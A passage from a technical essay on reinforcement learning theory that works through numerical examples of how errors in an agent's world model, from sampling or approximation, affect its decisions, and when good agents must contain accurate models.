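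The loss is a step function of the error. It is zero until the believed risk falls below about 0.0025, and 29.7 for any lower value. An agent that learns therefore only needs its estimate to land on the right side of this threshold. Suppose the owner can first watch n identical machines run hard for one day each, and then uses the fraction that broke as the estimated risk.

| Machines watched | Chance of choosing wrongly | Expected loss |
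|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 10.9 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.27% | 0.08 |

Between the first row and the last, the typical error in the estimated risk shrinks by a factor of about 3, while the expected loss shrinks by a factor of more than 100.

Errors overturn a small lead more easily than a large one, but the agent loses less value when that happens. It can choose wrongly only where the best action's lead is at most 2η, so a single mistaken decision loses at most 2η. The total loss is large only if the agent makes many such mistakes, each where the lead is just small enough for the errors to overturn it.

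### When little depends on what comes next

The worst-case bound assumes that a misplaced bit of probability moves the agent between a state worth V_max and a state worth nothing. Let R be the largest difference in value between states that might follow the same action. Replacing V_max by R in the first step of the simulation lemma gives

value error ≤ γkR/(1−γ)

Suppose that a broken machine earns nothing for one day and then works again. A breakdown then only delays earnings by one day, so the difference in value between a working and a broken machine is 0.99, about 1 per cent of what a working machine is worth. With the same false belief as before, the owner overvalues hard running by 0.88 instead of 40.7. The belief error is still 0.009, and a bound that uses only k and γ still allows a loss of 94.2. The owner's actual loss is zero because hard running is now the best policy.

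Long horizons are less dangerous when the agent can undo its mistakes. Suppose it can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the values of any two states under the best policy differ by at most D, because an agent in the worse state could go to the better one and lose at most about D in reward on the way. With D = 10, γ = 0.99 and k = 0.001, the agent misjudges the best policy's value by at most 1 per cent of V_max, compared with the simulation lemma's bound of 10 per cent.

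Some bounds measure the model's error directly by its effect on expected values. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024) uses the largest difference between the true and modelled averages of the next state's optimal value. Two distributions can be far apart in total variation and still give the same average. Jiang and colleagues likewise say that error measured through a value function describes a simplified model better than the distance between its probabilities and the true ones. The drawback is that the true optimal values are unknown until the true problem is solved, whereas total variation needs only the probabilities.

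### Errors from sampling

Agents often estimate their probabilities by counting. If an agent tries every action n times in every state and uses the observed frequencies as its model, its errors are random, and many of them offset one another.

Suppose an action has 1,000 equally likely next states and an agent tries it 1,000 times. The agent will miss about 37 per cent of the states and see others several times, so the total variation distance between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities is about 0.37. The worst-case bound allows an error this large to cause a very large loss of value for any agent that looks more than a few steps ahead. But the agent only uses the frequencies to estimate the average value of the next state. If those values lie between 0 and 100, the estimate is typically off by 1.6 at most, because the states the agent saw too often are worth about as much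 on average as those it missed.

This cancellation gives a typical error of V_max/√n per step, up to a constant factor, and over an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps it adds up to

value error ≈ 1/((1−γ)² √n)

The horizon still appears twice in the bound. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012) showed in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* that this dependence is too pessimistic, because the value of the next state can't be highly uncertain at every step.

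Their argument concerns the variance of the total discounted reward. Write W(s) for this variance when the agent starts in s and follows a fixed policy, and v(s) for the variance of the value of the next state. Then W satisfies a Bellman equation of its own:

W(s) = γ² · v(s) + γ² · Σ P(s′ | s) · W(s′)

The one-step variance v takes the place of the reward, and the discount factor is γ² because squaring a discounted amount squares the discount. The total discounted reward lies between 0 and V_max, so its variance W can't exceed V_max²/4, which is 2,500 at γ = 0.99. The one-step variances along the way, discounted by γ² per step, therefore can't add up to more than this on average.

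Averaging over n trials divides a standard deviation by √n, so the value error depends on the sum of the one-step standard deviations. That sum is largest when the variance is evenly spread. Over 100 steps, a total of 2,500 allows about 25 per step, which is a standard deviation of 5 and a sum of about 500. If every step could have the largest conceivable standard deviation, 50, the sum would be 5,000. (This ignores the difference between discounting by γ and by γ², which changes the result by only a constant factor.) In general,

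value error ≈ 1/((1−γ)^1.5 √n)

again up to constants and a logarithm. To keep the same absolute accuracy over a horizon ten times as long, the agent needs 1,000 times as many observations instead of 10,000 times.

The machine comes close to this limit. Under hard running, a working machine is worth 50.25 and has a 1 per cent chance of being worth nothing tomorrow, so the discounted value of tomorrow's state has a standard deviation of 4.95. Multiplying this by 50.25 discounted working days gives 249, so an owner who has watched 1,000 machines will typically misjudge the value of hard running by 249/√1,000, or about 8. To prove that the rate can't be improved, Azar and colleagues also used states that are very likely to return to themselves, where a small error in one probability recurs at every step.

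Azar and colleagues bound the error in the estimated optimal values, not the value loss. The loss is harder to bound because the agent chooses its policy with the same data used to estimate those values and can overfit.

Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, prove that the loss nevertheless obeys the same rate. With S states and A actions, it is at most

37 · √( ln(16·S·A/δ) / ((1−γ)³ n) )

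with probability at least 1−δ. Earlier theorems had extra logarithmic factors, changed the rewards slightly at random or covered only small losses. One from 2020 applied, at γ = 0.99, to losses of up to about a tenth of V_max. Zurek and Chen also found gaps in the proof of a lower bound that Azar and colleagues had published in 2013, and they supply a new one for agents that decide in advance how often to try each action.

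The formula gives a poor estimate of how many observations an agent needs. With 10 states, two actions, γ = 0.99 and 95 per cent confidence, it guarantees nothing until the agent has tried every action in every state about 1.2 million times, whereas the machine's owner did well after watching 1,000 machines. The formula is more useful for showing how the required number of observations changes with the horizon. If the allowed loss is a fixed share of V_max, that number grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ). If the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, there is no effective horizon, and Zurek and Chen show that the number grows instead with D, the time it takes to get from one state to another.

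### Random errors that do not cancel

Tětek and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion about random errors. They suppose that each believed probability is too high or too low by ε with equal chance, independently of the others, and prove that the expected loss can still be as large as

1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε/8))

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this is 11.0, compared with 99.5 in the worst case. In general, it is within a factor of 16 of the worst-case bound. Random errors in utility caused a quarter of the maximum loss, so in both cases randomness reduces the loss by at most a constant factor.

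The example is a variant of careful and careless running, in which careless running breaks the machine with probability ε. Half the time, the agent believes that careless running carries no risk, and then it has a good chance of running the machine carelessly. The errors don't average out over time because the agent picks the action that looks best, which favours errors that make an action look better than it is. Tětek and colleagues prove that the agent runs the machine carelessly at least one time in eight.

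The set-up is flawed because it shifts the probabilities of a working and a broken machine separately. Half the time, both shifts go in the same direction and the believed probabilities don't add up to 1. This is easily fixed by randomly choosing the believed probability that the machine keeps working and assigning the remainder to a breakdown. The theorem still holds because a broken machine earns nothing from then on, so the proof uses only the believed probability that it keeps working.

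A more serious limitation is that only the direction of the errors is random. The environment is still a bad one, in which a single accident destroys all future value and the dangerous action looks almost as good as the safe one. The size of the errors is also fixed, whereas the size of sampling errors depends on the probability being estimated. An agent needs only about 100 observations to get a typical error of 0.01 for an event with a probability of 1 in 100, but about 2,500 for an event with a probability of one half. Counting therefore gives comparatively accurate probabilities for rare disasters, which is where Tětek and colleagues put their errors. The variance argument relies on this extra accuracy, which is lost if all errors are assumed to have the same size.

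### When the agent can adjust its choice slightly

The machine's owner has only two options, so the choice is either right or wrong. Many agents instead set a quantity, such as a speed or a dose, and a small error in the model shifts the setting only a little. The value is almost flat near the best setting, so halving the shift cuts the loss to about a quarter.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, study a standard engineering problem in which a system drifts from its target and a controller applies a correction at each step. The next deviation is a linear function of the present deviation and the correction, plus a random shock, and the cost is quadratic in the deviation and the correction. The controller estimates the linear function from data and acts as if the estimate were true. The paper proves that if the estimate is off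 by ε, and ε is small enough, the extra cost is at most a constant times ε².

Suppose tomorrow's deviation is *a* times today's deviation, plus the correction, plus a shock with variance 1. The cost per step is the squared deviation plus the squared correction. The true value of *a* is 1, so the lowest possible average cost is 1.618.

| Believed a | Error | Extra cost per step | Share of the lowest cost |
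|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.0052 | 0.3% |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.021 | 1.3% |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.084 | 5.2% |

Each time the error in the believed a doubles, the extra cost becomes about four times as large. The errors in predicted cost are much bigger than the extra cost. With a believed a of 1.1, the controller overestimates the cost of its own policy by 0.135 and that of the best policy by 0.182. But because the two policies are nearly alike, these errors have the same direction and similar sizes, and most of the error cancels when the policies are compared. The worst case for false beliefs requires errors in opposite directions.

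Since estimation errors usually shrink like 1/√N with N observations, the extra cost shrinks like 1/N. Mania and colleagues compare this result with one for a cautious controller by Dean and colleagues, which allows for errors in its model and has a guarantee proportional to ε. The cautious controller has the better guarantee when errors are moderate, and it keeps the system stable at errors where the other controller may fail. In the example, a controller whose model sets a to 0 makes no correction, so the shocks accumulate and the average cost grows without limit.

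The theorem concerns undiscounted average cost, so it does not include an effective horizon. It includes a similar factor instead, which becomes large if the best controller is slow to bring the system back to its target.

### Continuous states and unlimited costs

The worst-case bound doesn't apply to this control problem because the costs have no upper limit, and total variation is a poor measure of error for a quantity that varies continuously.

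Suppose a model's prediction of tomorrow's temperature is always 0.01 degrees too high. The true and predicted temperatures are different outcomes, so the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the model were wrong by 50 degrees. Learning from data may not help either. A model that samples from a record of past temperatures gives all its probability to a finite list of values. If the true distribution is continuous, it gives those values probability zero, so the distance remains 1 however long the record is.

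Zhou and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For the faulty thermometer it is 0.01 degrees. If the value in the model changes by at most L per degree, the misplaced probability changes the average value of the next state by at most 0.01 · L. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Weighted-norm bounds on model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, give the resulting bound for an agent that knows the rewards:

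value loss ≤ 2γ · L · (Wasserstein distance)/(1−γ)

With γ = 0.99 and L = 2, the agent with the faulty thermometer loses at most 4 per cent of V_max.

This works only if similar situations have similar futures. Zhou and colleagues assume that one step multiplies the distance between two nearby states by at most a factor T, and that γT is below 1. If rewards change by at most c per degree, L is then at most c/(1−γT). At γ = 0.99, the assumption lets nearby states move apart by at most about 1 per cent per step. It fails near the edge of a cliff, where states a centimetre apart can have very different futures, and the Wasserstein distance is then a poor guide to the loss.

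Zhou and colleagues still require bounded costs. If costs are unbounded, even a good policy may have an infinite worst-case loss. In the discounted control problem, a policy's cost is a constant plus a multiple of the square of the starting deviation. If the chosen policy has a slightly larger multiple than the best one, the gap between their costs grows without limit as the starting deviation increases. Bozkurt and colleagues divide the loss in each state by a weight that grows with the state's cost, such as 1 plus the square of the deviation. They bound this ratio, and multiplying the bound by the weight gives a finite bound on the loss from each starting point.

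Bozkurt and colleagues also show that weights can help when costs are bounded. In their example, a shop's stock can range from 500 units down to a backlog of 500. Demand is at most 10 units a day and averages 4, but in the shop's model, average demand is 5 and the storage cost is slightly too low. The discount factor is 0.75. The best policy in both the model and the world is to restock to a fixed level every day. From the numbers in the example, that level works out at 3 units in the model and 2 in the world, although Bozkurt and colleagues give 2 for the model. A shop that starts with no stock and restocks to 3 has a total discounted cost of about 85, of which about 2 is due to the wrong model.

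The usual bound, which must hold for every starting stock, allows an extra cost of about 890, ten times the shop's total cost. Most of this comes from the model's error in storage costs at a stock of 500 units, which a shop that restocks to 3 never has. For a shop that starts with no stock, the weighted bound is roughly 80, which is much smaller but still nearly the shop's total cost. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, tighten such bounds further by rescaling the costs, which lets them trade errors in predicting what happens next against errors in costs.

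The weights must satisfy a stability condition. The expected weight tomorrow must be at most κ times the weight today, with γκ below 1, so that the agent doesn't drift into costly states faster than discounting shrinks their importance. Earlier work imposed this condition on every action, so the weights would have to allow for the shop ordering 500 units at any time, even though no sensible policy does that. Under this stricter condition, the best weights in the example are the same for all states, which brings back the bound of 890. Bozkurt and colleagues need the condition only for a few policies, including the best one and the one the agent chooses.

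## Does an agent need an accurate model to do well?

An agent with one fixed utility can choose optimally with a model that is wrong about almost everything, as long as the errors don't affect its estimates of value. An agent that has to succeed at many goals, or keep succeeding while its world changes, can tolerate much less error in its model. Under certain assumptions, an observer can infer the probabilities in the world from such an agent's choices, so the agent's policy must already contain them.

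### Wrong models that lose nothing

Suppose an action leads with equal chance to one of two states, worth 60 and 20, and the agent has no more choices to make in either. In the agent's model, the action always leads to a third state, worth 40, where the agent also has no more choices to make.

The belief error is 1, because the model gives zero probability to every outcome that can happen. But 40 is the average of 60 and 20, so every policy has the same value in the model as in the world, and the agent loses nothing. Grimm, Barreto and Singh, in *Approximate Value Equivalence* (2022), call a model with this property proper value equivalent.

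Value equivalence of order m is a weaker property that concerns only m steps at a time. One starts with a guess at the value of each state, simulates m steps under a policy, and adds the discounted rewards to the discounted guess for the final state. The model has the property if this total is the same in the model as in the world for a chosen set of policies and guesses. In general, only the full property, for all deterministic policies, guarantees that the agent will find the best policy.

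Learned models are never exactly equivalent, so Grimm and colleagues allow an error of ε. As before, if the value error is at most ε for every policy, the agent loses at most 2ε. If the model's m-step totals, computed from the true values, are off by at most ε, the value error is at most ε/(1−γᵐ). Neither bound depends on the belief error k. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 in one-step totals can produce a value error of up to 10, while the same error in 69-step totals can produce one of at most 0.2.

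The answer depends on which policies the model must value correctly. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) describes an agent in a room where a television shows static. A model that omits the static is bad at predicting what the agent will see, but according to the paper it gives every policy its true value. Strictly, this holds only for policies that ignore the screen, because an agent that chose its actions based on the static would need a model of the static to predict the results. But no agent gains anything by choosing this way, so the model still leads to the best policy.

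### What training for accuracy pays for

The usual way to learn a model is to maximise likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the observed data. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this gets every detail right. A model with limited capacity will get some details wrong, and maximising likelihood gives no extra weight to the details that affect value.

Lee, Yang and colleagues, in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), construct a case in which a model that compromises between predicting success and predicting irrelevant details always leads to the wrong choice. The case can be described with two computer programs, one of which the agent must run. The first succeeds with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.3. Each run also prints ten yes-or-no entries that are unrelated to success. An entry is "yes" 10 per cent of the time for the first program and 90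 per cent for the second. The agent's simple model uses a single rate for all 11 results of a program. The best-fitting rates are 0.16 for the first program and 0.85 for the second, so the agent runs the second, and its probability of success is 0.5 lower than if it had run the first. If the same model is fitted only to whether each run succeeds, it gets both probabilities right.

The model in this example is very crude, and a model with separate rates for success and for the other entries would choose correctly. But real models of complicated environments also can't represent everything, and logs of real programs contain far more text about progress than about results.

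Practitioners often complain that small errors compound when an agent simulates many steps with a learned model. Jiang (2024) points out in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that, in theory, the error as a share of V_max grows only in proportion to the effective horizon, which is no worse than for model-free methods and sometimes better. Jiang suggests that the trouble comes from another fault in training, in how models learn to predict single steps. The theory assumes a small total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions, which maximum likelihood can deliver. Many practical models instead predict one definite next state and minimise its squared distance from the observed one.

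If half of all cars pass a tree on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is a car driving straight into the tree. Jiang cites 2017 work by Talvitie in which models of screen images produced configurations that the real system could never show, and errors often grew rapidly afterward. A small squared distance is good enough if similar states have similar values, the same condition that made the Wasserstein distance useful. This condition holds in the linear control problem, where learned models work well in theory and in practice.

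Training the model to predict only rewards might avoid these problems, but Jiang analyses a version that can favour a wrong model even with unlimited data. This version is known informally as the "MuZero loss", after a program that plays board games and video games. The model starts from a recorded state and repeats the recorded actions, and training compares its predicted rewards with the recorded ones.

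In Jiang's example, the agent enters room A or room C with equal probability. Going left gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in C, and going right does the reverse, so an agent that looks around first always gets 1. In the wrong model, the agent always enters room B, where either direction gives 1/2. When the true model is run with the recorded actions, it samples a room independently of the recorded one. The two rooms differ half the time, so its mean squared error is 1/2. The wrong model always predicts 1/2, so its error is only 1/4, and training to minimize this error selects it. If an agent planning with the wrong model could take a certain reward of 0.75 instead of entering the rooms, it would do so and lose 0.25.

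### Why planning finds the errors

Choosing the plan that looks best favours overestimates, as it does with random errors in beliefs. Among equally good plans, a planner picks the one whose value its model overestimates most, even if the model's errors average zero over all plans.

Suppose that 100 plans are all worth 50 and that the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will be about 62.5 on average. With 10,000 plans, it will be about 69. An agent that picks the plan with the highest estimate gets less than it expected but loses nothing by its choice, because the plans are equally good.

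An agent loses value if its model makes very large errors about a few bad plans. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is worthless but looks better than all the others in the model. An agent that compares ten plans finds one of these about 1 per cent of the time and otherwise does fairly well. An agent that compares 10,000 is almost certain to find one and choose it, so it does worse than the first agent even though both use the same model.

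Jiang's second, more extreme example against the reward-prediction loss shows that predicting only rewards can make a dangerous error harder to notice. An agent moves left or right 20 times, and only the last move matters, with a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right. The model predicts the same rewards, except that it predicts 100 for moving right all 20 times. Any competent planner using the model will choose that sequence and get nothing. An agent that moves at random produces the sequence about once in a million attempts, so comparing predicted rewards with recorded ones is very unlikely to reveal the error. Comparing states would reveal it almost immediately, because each sequence of moves leads to a different state in the model, while all of them lead to the same state in the world.

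### Training a model against its planner

Dann and colleagues treat learning a model as a game in which one player looks for the policy with the largest value error and the other adjusts the model to reduce that error. Searching all policies is hard, so they replace the search with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which an agent's reward at each step is the size of the model's error there. A model's errors matter in proportion to how often a policy encounters them, so this agent will go where the errors do most harm. The largest total reward it can collect, multiplied by γ and by a constant for how steeply values change between neighbouring states, is an upper bound on the value error of any policy. They then use the data the agent gathers to correct the model.

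The first tests of the new method used five simulated control tasks, including a pendulum, a robot arm and a running robot. The initial data contained few examples from regions where the physics changes abruptly, such as contact with the ground. In those regions, a standard model's prediction errors were 1.55 to 2.20 times as large as the new method's. For the pendulum, the new method's error there was 0.081, compared with 0.178 for the standard model, but its average error was higher, at 0.076 compared with 0.055. It was therefore less accurate where accuracy mattered less. The comparison favours the new method, however, because it collected more data from the regions where it was weak, while the standard model learned only from the initial data.

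In the second, fairer test, both methods could take a million steps in the real task (itself a computer simulation), and a fresh agent then learned a policy entirely inside the resulting model. The standard method gathered its data with an agent that tried to maximise reward. Dann and colleagues ran the test five times on each of four tasks. Policies learned in the new models came close to the best possible reward in all four, while those learned in the standard models failed in three. A likely reason is that an agent pursuing reward soon stops visiting bad situations, so the model can be wrong about them, and the fresh agent then finds those errors. But the methods differed in how they collected data and trained the model, so the test can't show how much each change contributed.

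Earlier remedies accepted the errors and tried to limit the damage, for example by training several models and distrusting them where they disagree. Researchers have long known about the underlying problem. Lee, Yang and colleagues cite *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) and Kearns and Singh on how errors compound over simulated steps.

### Predicting only the decision

Lee, Yang and colleagues go further and use no model of what happens. They work with AI agents that solve machine-learning problems by writing many candidate programs, running them and keeping the best. Because a run can take hours, some agents save time by using a large language model to reason about how two programs would run and predict which is better. Lee, Yang and colleagues instead trained a system called ForeCritic to predict the better program directly, using 5,000 pairs of programs with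 known results.

On 12,438 other pairs, ForeCritic picked the better program 79.4 per cent of the time, compared with between 53 and 62 per cent for general-purpose language models and 54.5 per cent for the system ForeCritic started from. Many of the test programs had appeared in other pairs during training, but on 501 pairs where both programs were new, ForeCritic was right 71.5 per cent of the time.

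They also put ForeCritic into three existing agents and ran each once on ten tasks. The average time per task fell from about an hour to between 8 and 15 minutes. Average scores stayed within 0.01 of the original for two agents and rose from 0.527 to 0.607 for the third. These averages are hard to interpret because they combine raw scores from different tasks, and a lower score is better in three of the ten tasks. When the agents instead used another fast system that was right on only 56 per cent of pairs, all three average scores fell.

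The paper includes a proof that predicting the run can't beat the best direct choice. A language model derives its prediction of a run from the task and the code, so the prediction contains no information about the winner that they lack. The proof is correct, but it compares ideal decision makers. Lee, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a limited system may need to reason through the run to use the information it has. The language models in the comparison also had not trained on the 5,000 results. The experiment therefore shows that learning from real results helps a lot, but not that learning to predict the winner works better than learning to predict the run from the same results.

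Even perfectly predicting which program is more likely to win can be the wrong goal. In another of their examples, one program always scores 0.6, while a second scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and otherwise 0. The second wins more often, but its average score is about 0.31.

A system like ForeCritic also answers only one question. If its users later wanted to find the program that needs the least memory, they would have to retrain the system, whereas an accurate model of the run could answer both questions.

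### What good decisions reveal

Researchers have long disagreed about whether capable agents need models at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations. People on the other side often cite a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby, usually summarised as saying that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby count any fixed response as a model, even if the response is the same in every state.

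Richens and Everitt, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), prove a more informative result about an agent that makes a single decision and does well however someone interferes with its environment, as long as it is told about the interference. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, so has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

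A simpler example shows how one can recover a probability from such an agent's choices. Someone decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it in the rain or leaving it at home on a dry day is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0. The agent should therefore carry the umbrella when the probability of rain is above one half. Now suppose a machine makes it rain with a known probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. We raise q from zero and see when the agent starts to carry the umbrella. If it does so at q = 0.375, then the natural probability of rain, p, must satisfy

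0.375 + 0.625 · p = 0.5

which gives p = 0.2.

If the agent only comes within 0.02 of the best expected utility, it may switch at any total rain probability between 0.49 and 0.51. We would then infer a value of p between 0.184 and 0.216. Allowing twice the loss would roughly double this range. In general, Richens and Everitt prove that the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the loss when the loss is small, and is zero for an agent that always decides perfectly.

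The method also reveals causes. An agent that sees a barometer should rely on the reading on ordinary days but ignore it when someone has set the needle by hand. To get both cases right, the agent must know that the needle doesn't cause the rain. It can't learn this from a record of readings and weather alone, because the same statistics would fit if the needle did cause the rain.

The proof assumes that the agent does well under every random mixture of changes to any of the variables that affect its utility. It also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, since otherwise the agent could ignore the environment. The result holds for almost all environments, with exceptions such as those where a variable affects only the spread of the utility and not its average. The most important condition here is that the decision must not influence the part of the environment that determines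 the utility. This excludes Markov decision processes in which the agent's actions affect the next state. Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold for these too, because the condition mainly simplifies the proof.

### Betting on breakdowns

A second theorem covers agents that do change their environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. A goal is either a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. The theorem assumes that the agent's probability of success on every such goal is at least 1−δ times the highest possible. It also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, that the agent sees which state it is in, and that every state is reachable from every other.

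We can recover a probability by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observing which one it pursues. Suppose a machine breaks with probability 0.1 on each day it is run hard, and someone repairs it every night. The agent has to run it hard for 100 days, and must first press one of two buttons. If it presses green, it succeeds if the machine breaks at most 9 times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the machine breaks 10 or more times. Red is the better choice, with a 55 per cent chance of success. If we raise the limit from 9 to 10, green becomes better, with 58 per cent. If the agent switches from red to green at this point, we can infer that the machine breaks about 10 times in 100 days.

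An agent with δ = 0.2 may pursue the less likely goal if that goal's chance of success is at least 80 per cent of the other's. It could choose wrongly at a limit of 9, where the chances are 45 and 55 per cent, but not at 8 or 10. The estimate of the breakdown probability would be off by at most about 0.01.

For any transition with true probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the recovered probability has an error of at most

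√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

For small δ and large n, they give a smaller error, of the order of δ/√n + 1/n. In the machine example, the first term arises because the agent can misplace its switch by a distance roughly proportional to δ and to the typical variation in the number of breakdowns, which grows like √n. Dividing this distance by n days gives δ/√n. The 1/n term arises because the number of breakdowns is a whole number.

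The theorem does not apply to an agent that pursues only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices can't be used to bound any single probability. The agent still has to know which action makes a given result more likely, but it doesn't need to know the probability of that result.

They also tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more experience could handle longer sequences of subgoals, and the models recovered from them had a smaller average error. This error fell roughly as 1/√n, even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumption. Good average performance was enough for the method to work, at least in this small environment.

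One can object that the theorem assumes much of what it concludes. The goals in the proof amount to bets on how often something will happen, so it is no surprise that an agent that does well at them has information about those frequencies. The reply is that the agent needs to do well at only a small set of such goals, that other sets would probably also work, and that the theorem doesn't assume the agent has beliefs or plans with them. Because it doesn't assume this, the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the information. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

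Rare events are a more serious gap. With P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the general bound on the error is 0.015, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent may not know that the event can happen. The owner of the original machine had to distinguish a breakdown risk of 0.01 from one of 0.0025 to choose the right policy, and the bound guarantees this accuracy only once sequences reach almost 400 subgoals. The theorem doesn't cover that machine anyway, because nobody can repair it. It therefore excludes permanent damage, which caused the largest losses from false beliefs. Richens and colleagues also leave open what an agent must know if it can't observe everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses that case.

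### One goal or many

The arguments for and against needing an accurate model apply to different agents. A value-equivalent model only has to give the right values for one utility function. In the first example, the agent's model could replace an even gamble between places worth 60 and 20 with a certain outcome worth 40. If the better place becomes worth 100, the gamble is worth 60, but its value in the model is still 40.

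A model that values every policy correctly for every possible utility must have all its probabilities right. If one state has a utility of 1 and all others 0, the value of a policy is the expected discounted number of visits to that state. Repeating this for each state gives a table of visits, which determines the transition probabilities.

The example of the machine that nobody can repair shows how the need for accuracy can grow. The machine's true breakdown risk is 0.01, and the discount factor is 0.99. Suppose the utility of a gentle day, which was 0.8, can vary. Running the machine hard is better if this utility is below 1/(1+99p), where p is the breakdown risk, and running it gently is better if the utility is above that. With p = 0.01, the two are equally good at a utility of 0.5025. The table shows which beliefs about the risk lead to the right choice.

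| Utilities of a gentle day for which the owner chooses correctly | Breakdown risk the owner can believe in |
|---|---|
| 0.8 only | anything above 0.0025 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.0025 to 0.0152 |
| every multiple of 0.1 | 0.0067 to 0.0101 |
| every multiple of 0.01 | 0.0097 to 0.0101 |

An owner with a single utility can choose perfectly even if they believe the machine is certain to break on the first hard day. But an owner who chooses correctly at every multiple of 0.01 must be right about the risk to within 0.0003.

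Many goals require less accuracy if small losses are acceptable. If the owner can accept a loss of up to 5 (5 per cent of V_max), whatever a gentle day is worth, any belief between about 0.0082 and 0.0122 is accurate enough. This range is still narrow compared with the range in the first row of the table, where the owner loses nothing.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) advises that a model should capture the properties relevant to its purpose. A designer can follow this advice when the purpose is known and fixed. If the purpose may change, the designer can't tell in advance which errors will be harmless. An observer trying to infer the owner's beliefs faces a related limit, because every row of the table assumes the observer knows what a gentle day is worth to the owner.

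## Does experience cure ignorance and misjudged utility alike?

The bounds treat the agent's errors as fixed, but an agent can correct some errors by observing the world as it acts. False beliefs about things it regularly sees usually fade, but false beliefs about what would happen if it acted differently can last forever, even if it reasons perfectly. A misjudged utility is even harder to correct, because nothing the agent sees counts against it unless the agent already treats some observations as evidence about what is valuable.

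### How observations correct a forecast

Suppose the machine's owner is 99 per cent sure that the risk of a breakdown is 0.001 and gives the remaining 1 per cent to the true risk, 0.01. The owner watches other people's machines run hard. Each breakdown multiplies the odds of the higher risk by ten, and each day without one lowers them by about 1 per cent. The two hypotheses typically become equally likely after about 330 machine-days of watching.

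The same thing happens whenever the agent gives the truth some probability w at the start. Its probability for any sequence of observations is then at least w times the true probability. Wrong forecasts tend to lower the ratio of the two, and since the ratio can't fall below w, the errors have to fade. The squared total variation distance between the agent's forecast of the next observation and the true probabilities, summed over all time, is at most ½ · ln(1/w) in expectation. For w = 0.01 this is 2.3, so the agent can expect to be wrong by 0.1 or more at most 230 times.

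Blackwell and Dubins proved a more general theorem in 1962, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains and proves. Let Q be the true probabilities for the whole endless sequence of observations and P the agent's. If P gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under Q, then with probability 1 under Q, the total variation distance between their forecasts of the entire remaining future shrinks to zero. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that this condition, called absolute continuity, is also essentially necessary. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, an agent that is certain the coin is fair violates the condition, and no number of flips will change its forecast.

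The condition is strict enough to fail even when observers consider every possible bias of a coin. In an example from QuantEcon, two observers initially give heads probabilities of 0.11 and 0.89, while the true probability is 0.65. Both spread their beliefs over all possible biases, so both give probability zero to the long-run share of heads being exactly 0.65, and the theorem doesn't apply. A different theorem shows that their forecasts converge anyway. After 600 flips, their forecasts of the next flip differed by about 0.01, but their forecasts of the entire future still differed by 0.23. The smaller difference is the relevant one for planning because the belief error k concerns only the next step.

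An agent can't check the condition, because that would require the true probabilities. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) makes the related point that, under a Bayesian interpretation, the theorem concerns only the Bayesian's own beliefs.

### What free information is worth

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, by the agent's own expectation, free information never makes a decision worse. Frank Ramsey had sketched an unpublished version in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to another forerunner from 1931.

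Skyrms gives the short proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. Without the information, the agent must pick one action for all possible results. With it, the agent can still pick that action every time, but it can also pick the best action for each result. The expected value therefore can't fall, and it rises if some possible result would change the choice.

Suppose the owner thinks the risks 0.001 and 0.01 are equally likely. Hard running is worth 91.0 at the lower risk and 50.3 at the higher, an average of 70.6, so the owner runs the machine gently for 80. Watching 100 other machines run hard for a day would be worth nothing, because even if none broke, hard running would look worth only 79.3. If the owner watches 200 instead, there is a 48 per cent chance that none breaks, and hard running then looks worth 85.3. Watching 200 therefore raises the owner's expected value from 80 to 82.5.

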